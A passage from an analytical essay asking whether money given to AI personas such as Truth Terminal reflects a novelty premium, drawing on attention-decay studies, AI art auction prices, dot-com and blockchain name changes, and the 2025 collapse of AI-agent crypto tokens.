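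The typo was a weaker version of the same shock. It threatened both premiums at once, since a human pretending to be a bot is neither an AI author nor a new kind of agent. To isolate the novelty premium, a researcher could look for news that made the bot seem less new without casting doubt on its AI authorship, such as the discovery that a very similar bot had been doing the same thing for a year. A researcher could also show people the same AI-written posts, tell some that there was one such bot and others that there were hundreds, and compare how much each group gave.

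### How quickly attention fades

Researchers have measured how attention fades more carefully than how gifts decline. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (Wu and Huberman, 2007) studied Digg, a website where about a million users submitted news stories and voted for the ones they liked. Popular stories moved to the front page. Wu and Huberman collected the final vote counts of nearly 30,000 popular stories from 2006 and tracked votes on another 1,110 popular stories minute by minute for a day.

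Their model has two competing forces. Popularity feeds on itself, because people who know a story pass it on, while the story gradually stops being new. If N is the number of people a story has reached after *t* minutes, then:

N(t) = (1 + r(t) × X(t)) × N(t−1)

X is a random positive number representing how readily people spread the story in that minute. The novelty factor, r, starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero. If r stayed at 1, the total would keep growing by some percentage every minute forever. As r shrinks, growth slows until the total levels off.

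Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum:

log N(t) − log N(0) ≈ r(1)X(1) + r(2)X(2) + … + r(t)X(t)

In this model, the logarithm of a story's votes is a sum of many random terms, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. The Digg data fitted this well. The averages Wu and Huberman report imply that a typical popular story finished with about 700 diggs and that roughly one in six got more than 1,350. The model also implies that the average and the variance of log growth rise in a fixed ratio, and they did in the minute-by-minute data.

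To get r for a given minute, the researchers divided the average log growth in that minute by the average log growth in the first. It fell below 0.03 after three hours, and its shape was roughly:

r(t) ∝ e^(−0.4 × t^0.4)

This curve is a stretched exponential, which drops steeply at first and then has a longer tail than ordinary exponential decay. The paper's half-life of 69 minutes is the time a story takes to use up half of its total novelty, measured as the area under the curve. The novelty factor itself halves much sooner, within about 15 minutes on the fitted curve.

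In this model, novelty affects the logarithm of the audience, so modest differences in novelty produce large differences in attention. If a story would grow a hundredfold, the same story with half as much novelty at every minute would grow only about tenfold. If anything similar holds for bots, a second bot that seemed half as novel as the first might get far less than half the audience. This is an extrapolation because nobody in this study posted the same story twice.

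Digg stories usually left the front page after one to two hours, which is close to the half-life. Wu and Huberman say that votes slowed both because stories stopped being new and because they became harder to see, and the novelty factor r includes both effects. A platform's choices about what to display can therefore be mistaken for a loss of public interest. The best way to order a page can also depend on how quickly novelty fades. *Popularity, Novelty and Attention* (Wu and Huberman, 2008) compared two orderings in simulations with Digg's decay rates and found that the one that drew more attention changed abruptly around a critical rate of decay.

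The general burst-and-fade pattern is well supported. *An individual-based model of collective attention* (2009) found it again in 1,137 popular Digg stories from July 2007. *Collective Attention and the Dynamics of Group Deals* (2011) reports that earlier research on Twitter, Digg and YouTube found that attention decays in a consistent form, but over a different time scale on each site. The 69-minute figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI personas. GOAT was still climbing ten days after its launch, perhaps because its holders had a financial reason to keep talking about it.

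More recent work suggests that the cycles are getting shorter. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) used about 43 billion tweets to track the 50 most-used hashtags on Twitter in each hour. Hashtags stayed in this group for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Their popularity rose and fell more steeply, but the average peak stayed about the same. The researchers found similar acceleration in books, film ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions, but little or none in scientific citations or visits to Wikipedia.

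Film tickets are the closest of these to money, and none of the data involve AI personas. The hashtag result supports both sides of the argument about windfalls. Each hashtag loses its audience sooner, but more of them reach the top, with about 47% more entering the top 50 in 2016 than in 2013. The stable peaks don't indicate a new bot's chance of success, because the study only followed hashtags that had already become hits.

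### One bot or all bots

Digg had nearly 30,000 popular stories in a year, or about 80 a day. Each went stale within hours, but users found about 80 more to vote for the next day. Fading interest in one item is therefore poor evidence that interest in its whole kind is fading. People who tire of Truth Terminal's jokes may still be delighted by the next bot, or they may be tired of all chatbots with wallets before the next one has posted anything.

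The model that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues use helps to make the difference precise. For the volume L of content about some topic, it can be written in words as:

growth of L = r_p × L × (1 − boredom with this topic − competition from other topics)

The first part is imitation, as in the Digg model, with r_p as the rate at which people produce new content. Boredom depends on how much content about the same topic people have recently consumed. Competition depends on how much content about other topics is currently around. Raising the rates of production and consumption together, with everything else unchanged, reproduced the faster rises and falls at the same peak height. In the simulations, adding topics lowered the peaks.

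It matters a lot whether the second bot counts as a new topic or the same topic as the first. A new topic has to compete with the first bot for attention, but people are not yet bored with it. If it is the same topic, it starts with all the boredom that the first bot has built up. The truth is probably in between, and one could add a number *s* to the model for how much boredom spreads from one bot to another, from 0 (every bot starts fresh) to 1 (a new bot is as stale as its predecessors). The claim that windfalls shrink because people get used to AI personas implies that *s* is large. The Digg and hashtag studies do not estimate *s* or anything like it.

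Boredom in this model also wears off because content from the distant past stops counting, so topics can come back. Even if *s* were close to 1, a long quiet period might make AI personas interesting again.

To learn about bots as a kind, one has to compare bots that launched at different times when they were the same age, for instance by the gifts each received in its first month. A chart of GOAT's price can't do this because it follows a single item as it gets older. The comparison should also include the bots that nobody noticed. Otherwise, it will have the same problem as the hashtag data and show only how the successful bots did.

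### What would count as a recurrence

A windfall can recur for the same agent, as it did when Truth Terminal's Fartcoin took off after GOAT, but this is little evidence that other agents will receive one.

Another agent of the same kind, with a similar character, wallet and following, can also receive a windfall. This would weaken the sceptical argument most, provided that the sum was comparable and the market was not much hotter. If the tenth and hundredth such agents still received these payments, novelty could not have been most of the reason for the original ones.

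The money can also go to a new kind of first, such as an AI that does something in public that no AI has done before. This is compatible with a large novelty premium. AI systems as a group could keep receiving windfalls, but the number would depend on the supply of new firsts, and an ordinary agent could expect nothing.

A sceptic can describe almost any success after the fact as the first of a new kind, so researchers need to define the kind before they look at how much money the personas received. They could define it, for example, as "a chatbot with a public account, a wallet and a comic personality". If the next success fits this definition, it counts as a recurrence, even if its jokes are about something else.

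"Commonplace" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that many agent tokens are on sale, or that people deal with AI agents in everyday life. Tokens can become common within weeks, because anyone can make a coin in minutes, but everyday contact with agents spreads much more slowly. In late 2024 there were already thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honour, while most people had probably never dealt with an AI agent that had its own wallet. They were familiar with chatbots, though, so an AI that could talk was not new to them.

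A flood of tokens would reduce payments by splitting the available money among more coins, even if every bot still amazed every buyer, while everyday use would reduce them by removing the surprise, even if there were only a few tokens to buy. The novelty premium as defined above includes both effects unless we specify which sense of "common" we mean. A fall in token prices soon after a flood of new coins is much better evidence of crowding than of lost surprise.

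Everyday use might also increase payments. Someone who already pays agents to run errands has a funded wallet and some practice sending them money, so tipping a bot that made her laugh would take a few seconds.

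## Earlier firsts and what their imitators earned

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that payments shrink as a kind of agent becomes common. This is hard to test on AI personas alone because they are so recent. But people have paid surprising sums for new things before, and in several cases we know roughly what the imitators earned.

### Pictures by machines and robots

In October 2018, Christie's in New York auctioned *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which a French collective called Obvious had made with a machine-learning algorithm that drew on historical paintings. Christie's expected $7,000 to $10,000. Bidding lasted more than six minutes and ended at $350,000, or $432,500 with fees, according to Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500*. Dobush (2018) reports in *There’s Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated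 Painting Christie’s Sold for $432,500* that the buyer was an anonymous phone bidder.

Mario Klingemann, a German pioneer of AI art, compared the Belamy portrait to a children's connect-the-dots picture and correctly predicted that the next AI work at auction would not sell for anything like as much. That work was his own. In March 2019, Sotheby's in London sold his *Memories of Passersby I*, an installation that generates an endless stream of imaginary portraits on two screens, for £40,000 ($51,012) with fees. Artnet News called the price an anticlimax. It was 12% of what the Belamy portrait had sold for less than five months earlier.

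This is about as clean a comparison as the art market offers. Little time had passed, and Klingemann had the better reputation, so lost novelty is a natural explanation for the lower price. The sale was also the first auction of an AI work in Europe, but that doesn't seem to have raised the price.

*AI artwork flops at auction, robot apocalypse not here yet* (Alemoru, 2019) is too harsh in calling the sale a flop, though. Bidding reached £32,000 before fees, within Sotheby's estimate of £30,000 to £40,000. Sotheby's had apparently, and rightly, priced the work as a Klingemann rather than as a second Belamy.

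The Belamy price is also a noisy measure of demand. Bidding at an auction stops when the second most eager bidder drops out, so the result shows that two people were willing to pay roughly $350,000 that morning. If one of them had not bid, the portrait might have sold for a small fraction of that, and Klingemann's result would have looked respectable.

The next large payment came two years later and involved Sophia, a humanoid robot built by a Hong Kong company. In March 2021, the online marketplace Nifty Gateway auctioned *Sophia Instantiation*, a 12-second video in which a portrait by the Italian artist Andrea Bonaceto turns into the robot's digital painting. It sold for $688,888 as an NFT, a blockchain token that records who owns a digital item. Hypebeast's *Sophia the Robot's Hand-Painted NFT Self-Portrait Fetches Over $700,000 USD* puts sales from the whole collection, which included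 other works in editions of 30, at over $1 million.

NFT prices were very high that month. CNN notes that a collage by the digital artist Beeple had just sold for over $69 million, and that the musician Grimes had taken $6.3 million on Nifty Gateway in under 20 minutes. A human musician thus earned about six times as much as the robot on the same site. Sophia's earnings were probably due more to the market than to the robot's novelty, though the novelty may have helped.

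On 7 November 2024, four weeks after GOAT appeared, Sotheby's sold a portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that the British gallerist Aidan Meller devised. The price was $1,084,800. The Art Newspaper (2024) counts 27 bids and says that Sotheby's first announced $1.3 million by mistake. Fortune's *Robot artist Ai-Da’s portrait of Alan Turing shatters auction records* (2024) called the painting the first artwork by a humanoid robot to sell at auction, but Sophia's picture had sold at auction more than three years earlier.

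| Work | Date | Price with fees | Presented as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Edmond de Belamy* | October 2018 | $432,500 | First AI portrait at auction |
| *Memories of Passersby I* | March 2019 | $51,012 | First AI work auctioned in Europe |
| *Sophia Instantiation* | March 2021 | $688,888 | A robot's self-portrait, as an NFT |
| *A.I. God* (Ai-Da) | November 2024 | $1,084,800 | First humanoid-robot artwork at auction |

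Antiques and The Arts Weekly reports that the auction with Ai-Da's picture totaled $1,250,640, which leaves about $166,000 for everything else. HENI's *Ai-Da Robot Leads Sotheby's, Online $1.29m 'Digital Art Day Auction'* (2024) counts 15 works sold, so the other 14 averaged about $12,000. A rising market for digital art would have raised the prices of those lots too, so it cannot explain why Ai-Da's picture sold for about 90 times their average.

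HENI adds that the lot carried a guarantee, meaning somebody had promised the seller a minimum price before the sale. The 27 bids still suggest real competition.

Christie's held an auction of AI art in early 2025, and all the lots together sold for less than Ai-Da's one painting. By then, buyers were regularly buying AI art at prices closer to those of other contemporary art. A category can apparently keep selling after its novelty fades, but at lower prices than the ones that made it famous.

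### A million pixels

The internet's best-known novelty windfall is the Million Dollar Homepage. In August 2005, Alex Tew, a British student, divided a web page into a million pixels and offered them to advertisers at a dollar each, in blocks of 100. The page sold out within about five months. Copies appeared almost immediately, since anyone could build one in an afternoon. None is known to have earned close to as much, though nobody seems to have counted what they earned.

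Advertisers bought space on the first page because press coverage had drawn readers to it. A second page with the same layout had no such audience to offer them. Similarly, people filled Truth Terminal's wallet with tokens partly for publicity.

Tew himself tried again in late 2006 with Pixelotto, which added a prize draw, and sold only a fraction of the space. The comparison is useful because his talent and fame were roughly the same both times. But he also changed the offer and raised the price, so novelty may not explain the whole difference.

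### Companies that adopted a fashionable word

Finance offers much larger samples. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied 95 firms that added ".com" to their names in 1998 and 1999. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise that exceeds the rise in a benchmark such as the whole market. If a share rises 80% over ten days while its benchmark rises 6%, the abnormal return is 74%.

The firms gained an average of 74% over the ten days around their name-change announcements. Rau, in *Name Changes*, reports no later reversal and a similar effect regardless of how much a firm had to do with the internet.

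The software retailer Egghead was the first company to add ".com" to its name, according to *When Good Names Go Bad* (2004). Shareholders of the 94 or so companies that followed made large gains on average, which counts against the idea that imitators earn little.

However, the average could hide a decline in gains from earlier to later firms. If the first ten firms had gained 700% each and the other 85 nothing, the average would still have been 74%. Rau's point about internet involvement doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare firms by when they changed their names.

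Lamont points out in *Name changes as a bubble symptom* that most of these shares also traded over the counter, away from the big exchanges. As with a memecoin, a few small trades can push up the price of an obscure share without anyone being able to sell much at the new price.

After the crash of 2000, investors rewarded companies for dropping ".com" from their names. That December, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that companies were removing the suffix as fast as they had once added it, and one manager compared it to a scarlet letter. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005), in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*, found that shares of firms that dropped it earned abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement.

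The crash seems to have mattered more than familiarity. Investors had seen dozens of these name changes and kept rewarding them while internet shares were rising. When those shares fell, investors began to reward the opposite change.

Share prices tell us what traders gained, and the company itself may receive nothing. Mutual funds are different, because investors hand their money to the fund. In another study, Cooper, Gulen and Rau looked at funds that renamed themselves to match a fashionable investment style or to escape an unfashionable one. Rau reports that these funds drew excess inflows of 30% on average over the following year, although their performance had not improved. So a new label can bring in actual money, even when many other funds have recently done the same thing. (The fund has to invest that money for its customers and keeps only the fees.)

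### Blockchain announcements

The next craze, blockchain, produced smaller and shorter-lived rewards. Companies listed in the United States announce important news in a form called an 8-K. In *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019) collected each firm's first 8-K that mentioned blockchain. They called a filing "Existing" if the firm described something like an actual product, and "Speculative" if it offered only a vague plan.

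Speculative blockchain filings multiplied in the last quarter of 2017, as bitcoin soared. Investors bid up the firms' shares in the first seven days after a filing, but the gain soon disappeared. Feng, Li and colleagues contrast it with the lasting gain from ".com" names. Cheng and colleagues caution that few of the firms had developed successful blockchain projects.

In *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation*, Autore, Clarke and Jiang estimate that the initial share-price reaction to a firm's blockchain investment averaged close to 13%, with reversals over the following three months. Investments that were at an advanced stage, or that later appeared in the firm's accounts, drew a larger initial reaction and little or no reversal. Even during a mania, investors could to some extent tell these investments from more speculative ones.

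The 13% and 74% figures measure different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that the market had learned from the dot-com years. The 13% figure is for announcing a blockchain investment, which is a smaller step than renaming the company. When Long Island Iced Tea Corp. became Long Blockchain Corp. in December 2017, its shares rose almost 300%.

Cheng and colleagues found a stronger reaction when bitcoin was rising faster. Rewards seem to have been largest around the time when such announcements were most common, whereas early filings should have earned the most if buyers had mainly been paying for newness. The timing suggests that a rising market can outweigh crowding, at least for a few months.

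### From Mynd.ai to Allbirds

Lamont finds 33 AI-themed name changes on the major American exchanges between 2023 and April 2026: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in the first months of 2026. One of the earliest was Gravitas Education Holdings' change to Mynd.ai in April 2023. As far as Lamont knows, neither Mynd.ai nor any other company in his sample that changed its name before April 2026 saw its share price soar.

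In April 2026, Allbirds, a failing shoe company, announced that it would rent out AI computing hardware under the name NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market capitalisation from $22 million to $148 million. Soon afterwards, Myseum, an unrelated company with annual revenue of $550, renamed itself Myseum.AI, and its shares rose 129%.

Allbirds came after roughly thirty other AI name changes and drew a far bigger reaction than any of them. This is the opposite of what would happen if windfalls shrank steadily with each imitator. Lamont argues that Allbirds was well placed to become a joke investment because consumers already knew the brand and it had once been a stock-market favourite. It was also absurd for a wool-sneaker company to sell computing power, and the same move by a software firm would have been less funny.

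FashionUnited's *From shoe company to AI* reports that the shares fell more than 35% the next day. From a close of about $17, that would leave them at $11 or a little less, still more than four times their price before the announcement.

Algorhythm Holdings, formerly a karaoke company called The Singing Machine, attracted little notice when it changed its name in 2024. According to NDTV Profit's *Allbirds' AI Bubble Pops*, its shares more than tripled in February 2026 over its work on AI for logistics, then fell 70%. A fall of that size would leave a share that had exactly tripled 10% below its starting price.

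When Allbirds announced the new business, it also announced a deal for up to $50 million in funding, more than twice its market capitalisation at the time. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June the company had doubled the financing to $100 million and changed its name again, to Smartbird. It had no customers and no data centres. The funding was an investment, so it isn't a windfall, but a late imitator gained access to a lot of capital by using a fashionable word.

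Shares also move by mistake, which is Lamont's best evidence against the view that these prices reflect real news about a firm's plans. The share price of Greenland Technologies, a machinery company in New Jersey, moved sharply when the territory of Greenland was in the news. Some buyers clearly respond to a word without checking what it refers to, and they could do the same with the word "agent".

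### What ChatGPT did for older tokens

Saggu and Ante (2023) asked whether OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 raised the prices of existing cryptocurrencies that belonged to projects with an AI theme. ChatGPT had no connection with any cryptocurrency, and these tokens were already on sale when it was released, whereas the firms in the earlier cases rushed to copy a success.

They could not simply compare prices before and after, because the whole crypto market was moving. They needed an estimate of what AI tokens would have done without ChatGPT. A synthetic control provides one by mixing assets that the event should not have affected. Researchers choose the weights so that the mix follows the asset of interest closely before the event, and then keep those weights fixed:

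estimated effect = return on AI token − (w₁ × return on token 1 + w₂ × return on token 2 + …)

In an invented example, a mix of 70% token A and 30% token B tracks an AI token well through the autumn. After the launch, A rises 10% and B falls 10%, so the mix rises 4% (0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 10%). If the AI token rises 40%, the estimated effect of the launch is the difference, 36 percentage points. Saggu and Ante used a variant called synthetic difference-in-differences, which also weights the dates before the event and allows for a constant gap between the asset and the mix.

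The study found that AI tokens beat the comparison by tens of percentage points over the two months after the launch. The tokens' prices also moved with Google searches about AI, which fits the idea that attention drove the gains.

The method could overstate ChatGPT's effect in two ways. If traders sold other coins to buy AI ones, the comparison mix would fall. The mix also accounts for movements of the whole crypto market but not for other AI news, which was plentiful that winter, so some of the gain may have come from that news.

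Even allowing for both, the result complicates the second premise. A new first can benefit older things in the same category, including ones that never attracted much interest. A spectacular new AI persona might therefore bring money to its predecessors as well as take it from them.

### Testing the two patterns

Klingemann's sale and the pixel pages suggest that a close imitator earns far less than the original. Sophia and Ai-Da suggest that a new kind of first can still sell for a high price years later. Both can be true if novelty wears off separately for each kind of thing. A newcomer's earnings would then depend mainly on how different it is from what people have already seen.

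Ai-Da was not the first of its kind if the kind is defined in advance as "a humanoid robot whose art sells at auction". Sophia came first, and Ai-Da earned 57% more than Sophia. Narrowing the definition to physical paintings would make Ai-Da the first, but that definition would be chosen after the fact.

Buyers may respond to what seems new to them, even if something similar has sold before. News coverage presented Ai-Da's painting as a first, and many bidders may have forgotten Sophia's NFT or never heard of it. If so, novelty can return with time as well as through invention, as the earlier model of attention, in which boredom wears off, would predict.

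Neither version explains the companies. The ".com" firms were nearly identical in the relevant respect and came within two years of one another, and Myseum followed Allbirds within days, so nobody had time to forget the earlier examples. In all these cases, buyers expected other buyers to follow, and someone who hopes to resell next week doesn't need to find the word ".com" new.

The most plausible reading is that copies earn little in ordinary conditions and can earn a lot in a boom. The Belamy portrait and Klingemann's work sold within months of each other, without an obvious boom in AI art, and at very different prices. The evidence is thin because it depends heavily on that one pair of auctions. Ai-Da's success in a sale where the other lots were cheap also shows that a boom isn't always necessary.

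What imitators of AI personas earn during a crypto boom is therefore poor evidence about whether novelty matters. A comparison in a quiet market would be much better evidence.

### The firsts nobody remembers

We know about all the art cases and the Million Dollar Homepage because they succeeded, so they are also a biased sample. Thousands of people have presumably tried something new online and received nothing, and no newspaper reported it.

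This can make a novelty premium appear where none exists. Suppose that every AI picture, whether a first or an imitation, has a one in ten chance of attracting two obsessive bidders and selling for $400,000. Otherwise it sells for $40,000. If firsts become famous only when they sell for $400,000, their imitators will sell for much less, $76,000 on average (0.1 × $400,000 + 0.9 × $40,000). Prices will seem to fall by 81% after a famous first, although buyers in this example don't care about novelty.

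Klingemann's 12% is close to that. His result would be quite likely even without a novelty premium, because nine in ten imitators would sell for the lower price.

Studies that start from a full list of firms avoid most of this bias. Lamont's list is valuable because it includes companies like Mynd.ai, which changed its name early but, as far as he knows, saw no dramatic jump.

Selection bias also makes firsts look more lucrative than they are. Belamy, Tew and Truth Terminal are rare successes, so forecasters should expect a future persona to earn much less than these three did, even if it really is new.

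### How AI personas differ

Buyers of paintings and shares can hope to resell them, and that hope seems to have kept imitators' prices high in the booms. It applies much more to people who buy an agent's coin than to people who donate to the agent, because donors receive nothing they can resell. The finance studies are therefore a better guide to coins like GOAT than to gifts like Andreessen's.

The supply of AI personas is also easier to expand. An auction house can limit how many robot paintings come up for sale, and a listed company needs board approval and some paperwork to change its name, but anyone can launch a persona and a coin in an afternoon. Crowding should set in faster than it did for art, and probably faster than it did for ".com" names.

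On the other hand, a persona can keep posting, build an audience and replace jokes that wear out, whereas a painting sells once and a suffix never improves. Sophia and Ai-Da are the closest precedents, because each is a continuing character whose human managers can keep looking for new firsts. Nifty Gateway promised that Sophia's collection would be the "first of many". But a robot's managers need months to arrange each event, while a capable AI agent could try new material every day at almost no cost.

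## The 2025 fall of AI-agent tokens and its causes

AI-agent tokens boomed for about three months after GOAT appeared in October 2024, then lost more than three quarters of their value. Prices fell just as agents with tokens stopped being rare, which fits the sceptical argument, but many crypto assets unrelated to AI also fell in 2025. We therefore need to know how much of the collapse was specific to agents before asking whether lost novelty caused it.

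### From $20 billion to $4.4 billion

According to Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025), the combined market capitalisation of AI-agent tokens reached about $20 billion on 6 January 2025 and fell to $11.3 billion within about a week. The three largest tokens, VIRTUAL, ai16z and Fartcoin, lost between 42% and 52% in seven days. VIRTUAL is the token of Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people launch agents with their own tokens.

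Other reports give different totals for the same weeks. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) puts the sector at just over $15 billion in early January and $12.55 billion on January 13. ForkLog's *AI-agent token market cap drops nearly 17%* (2025) gives $11.4 billion after a one-day fall of 16.6%. The totals differ partly because trackers count different tokens. ForkLog's figure comes from CoinGecko, which included the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance's $3 billion token. Blockworks used Cookie.fun, which apparently left that token out but counted Fartcoin, a coin with no agent of its own.

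The fall continued into February. BeInCrypto's *Crypto AI Agents Struggle as Market Cap Drops 13%* reported a market cap of $6.42 billion for the sector and $811 million for VIRTUAL, which had stood at $4.6 billion on New Year's Day. Cookie.fun had grown from 1,250 to 1,387 agents between 7 and 24 January, but had added only 13 since. The number of "smart accounts" interacting with these projects fell from 19,069 on 17 January to 7,541. BeInCrypto's later *AI Agent Market Plunges 77%, but Could a Comeback Be Ahead?* reported a sector market cap of $4.4 billion, 77.5% below the peak.

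Some of the engagement figures are hard to reconcile with boredom as the trigger. Prices had already dropped by more than 40% when Cookie.fun counted those 19,069 accounts. If traders had sold because they had lost interest, engagement should already have been low. BeInCrypto gives no count from before the crash, so engagement may have been even higher at New Year. People also talk less about coins that are losing them money, so the price fall could easily have caused the later slump in engagement.

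GOAT had faded well before the rest of the sector. The Block reported on 13 January that it had traded at about $0.50 a week earlier, which implies a capitalisation of roughly $500 million. That was already more than 60% below its $1.3 billion peak, while the sector as a whole was at a record. Traders had apparently tired of the original coin while still paying more and more for newer ones.

These figures are for agent tokens, but many reports use a much wider category of "AI tokens" that includes projects such as Render, which sells computing power, and Filecoin, which sells data storage. ForkLog's *AI Token Market Cap Plummets by 75% Over the Year* reports that this category fell from $69.9 billion in December 2024 to $16.8 billion about a year later. Render lost 82%. People don't buy Render because they like a chatbot's persona, so this wider fall is more useful as a comparison than as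 evidence about personas.

### The end of ai16z

ai16z, the best-known agent project after Truth Terminal, ended very publicly. It launched in October 2024 as an investment fund that an AI agent would supposedly manage, and its token peaked at about $2.7 billion in January 2025. The project renamed itself ElizaOS that month after objections from the venture firm a16z.

In April 2026, the law firm Burwick Law filed a class action against the founder, Shaw Walters, and his company, Eliza Labs. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the suit claimed that Walters and other insiders controlled a fund they had advertised as autonomous, and that they had diluted holders when they replaced the old token with a new one. In August, Walters announced that the team had settled by handing over its remaining treasury and other available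 funds. He called the claims ridiculous, said the team could not afford to fight them, and declared the token "dead".

A settlement of this kind suggests that very little money was left, but it doesn't establish that the claims were true. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* puts the treasury's peak value at $23 million and lists only $138,957 in November 2025, though the later figure may be incomplete, as with the figure for Truth Terminal's wallet.

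In the complaint, the holders objected that humans had been running something sold to them as an AI. If they were sincere, they cared whether the AI was real, as GOAT's holders had when they saw the typo. The lawsuit came fifteen months after the price peak, so it can't have started the fall.

### Who gained and who lost

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, published by Jay Yu, Amy Zhao and Danning Sui in May 2026, is the most detailed study of the collapse. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Both companies benefit when people invest in crypto, and the paper is gentle in its conclusions, attributing the losses to an immature market rather than a flawed idea. However, its numbers are easier to trust because they reflect badly on the industry.

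Yu, Zhao and Sui narrowed about 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects to 1,035 that offered some kind of automated investing or investment advice. They compared prices and treasuries for ten agents built with the ElizaOS or Virtuals software. They also examined profits and losses using 925,323 wallets that had held tokens from eleven projects on the Solana blockchain, including Truth Terminal and Zerebro. A project needed a public treasury address and visible trading to qualify, which probably excluded most of the complete failures, such as many of the 17,000 agents launched on Virtuals by September 2025.

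The profit measure matches each sale with the oldest tokens the wallet still holds. If a trader buys 100 tokens at $1 each and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2, she makes $100 on the first 100 and loses $50 on the other 50, for a realised profit of $50. If the price then falls to $0.50, her remaining 50 tokens, which cost $150, are worth $25. That is an unrealised loss of $125, so she has lost $75 overall.

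This measure counts free tokens as purchases, so it would understate the profit of a founder who gave himself tokens at launch.

The tokens fell 93% on average from their all-time highs. Six of the ten agents in the price comparison peaked between 2 and 14 January 2025. Projects with different products and teams would be unlikely to start falling in the same two weeks for separate reasons, so Yu, Zhao and Sui sensibly conclude that shared enthusiasm was driving the prices.

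By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. This total depends heavily on one project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 9,982 of the wallets. Those wallets lost an average of $16,614 each, or about $166 million altogether. Without that project, the net loss would have been about $26 million.

The net figure is the difference between much larger gains and losses. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains, an average of roughly $700,000 each. Total gains must therefore have been about $2.2 billion, and total losses about $2.4 billion.

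Most wallets lost money or broke even. The median wallet lost $3.93 on ai16z and one cent on Truth Terminal. Losses were also concentrated, with one Truth Terminal wallet losing $96.8 million. That wallet may well belong to an exchange that held tokens for thousands of customers, though it could belong to a single person.

The paper gives two figures for the peak of holders' combined gains, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. The larger seems more likely to be the real total, because the gains of ai16z's holders alone peaked at $2.45 billion, and holders of other tokens probably had gains at around the same time. Either way, most of these gains were unrealised. The ai16z holders' gains came to about nine tenths of the token's peak market capitalisation of $2.7 billion, and they could never have sold all their tokens at the peak price.

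The peak treasuries of the ten agents add up to about $27 million, less than 1% of their tokens' combined peak market capitalisations. Axelrod, an agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak and a treasury that never exceeded $2,244. The 93% fall in token prices therefore mainly reflects traders' behaviour, and doesn't mean that people became 93% less willing to give agents money.

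Nearly all the treasuries peaked after their matching tokens did, often days or weeks later. Yu, Zhao and Sui infer that capital kept arriving after speculation had peaked, which would be mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to fund an agent. However, the treasuries held many other small coins, and they could have peaked later because those coins did.

### The falling market

Solana's own currency, SOL, is a natural benchmark, because traders used it to buy most of these tokens. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reports that SOL fell 54% from peak to trough during the study period, October 2024 to November 2025. To compare the two falls, divide what was left of the agent token by what was left of SOL:

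(1 − 0.93) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.07 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.15

A typical agent token bought at the top lost about 85% of its value relative to SOL.

SOL is one of the largest cryptocurrencies, though, and small coins had a much worse year. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Reels From a $200 Billion Crash as Casino Crowd Moves On* (2025) reports that an index of 50 smaller tokens had fallen nearly 70% by early December. A token down 93% lost about 77% relative to that index, since 0.07 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.23.

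The answer depends a good deal on the benchmark and dates. *Altcoin market falls $800 billion short as retail traders vanish* (Ghosh, 2025) reports that a MarketVector index of the same description was down only 57% in late October, while bitcoin was up 18%. The Defiant's *2025 Marks a Year to Forget for Altcoins* (2025) cites a different small-coin index that fell 43%. CF Benchmarks' *Weekly Index Highlights, December 22, 2025* (2025) shows SOL down 34.8% for the year and bitcoin down 6.4%.

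| Benchmark | Period | Its fall | Further loss of a token down 93% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 smaller tokens | 2025, to early December | nearly 70% | 77% |
| The same kind of index | 2025, to late October | 57% | 84% |
| SOL, peak to trough | October 2024 to November 2025 | 54% | 85% |
| TradingView's "Others" index | 2025 | 43% | 88% |
| SOL, calendar year | 2025, to 22 December | 34.8% | 89% |
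| Bitcoin | 2025, to 22 December | 6.4% | 93% |

No number in the last column, not even the smallest, measures how much of the fall is explained by lost novelty.

The 93% fall is measured from each token's own highest price, while most of the benchmarks are measured from New Year. A coin that starts the year at $1, rises to $10 and ends the year at $1 is down 90% from its high but flat for the year. The difference in starting points therefore makes the tokens look worse than those benchmarks even if their prices moved identically.

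A bigger problem is that these tokens were extremely sensitive to the market. Sherwood News' *Meme coins face steep meltdown amid broad market decline* (2025) quotes a crypto founder who calls memecoins "leveraged crypto", since they tend to exaggerate whatever the rest of the market does. A simple way to model this is:

share of token's value left = (share of market's value left)^s

Here *s* is the token's sensitivity to the market, and a token with *s* = 1 falls exactly as far as the market. SOL kept 46% of its value, so a token with *s* = 2 would keep 21% and one with *s* = 3 would keep about 10%. At *s* = 3.4, a token would keep 7%, and the market alone would account for the entire 93% fall.

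A sensitivity of 3.4 is high but possible. ForkLog describes a day in January 2025 when agent tokens fell 16.6% and the whole crypto market fell 6%, which implies a sensitivity of about 2.9. One day of sharp falls can't establish the true value, especially since part of the drop could have been specific to agents.

The wider market poorly explains how the collapse began, however. The Block reports that ai16z fell by half in the week to 13 January while bitcoin stayed at around $95,000. Even a token highly sensitive to market movements would not halve because of a flat market. Something else started the fall in agent tokens, and the weakness of the wider market then made it much deeper.

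### Other memecoins

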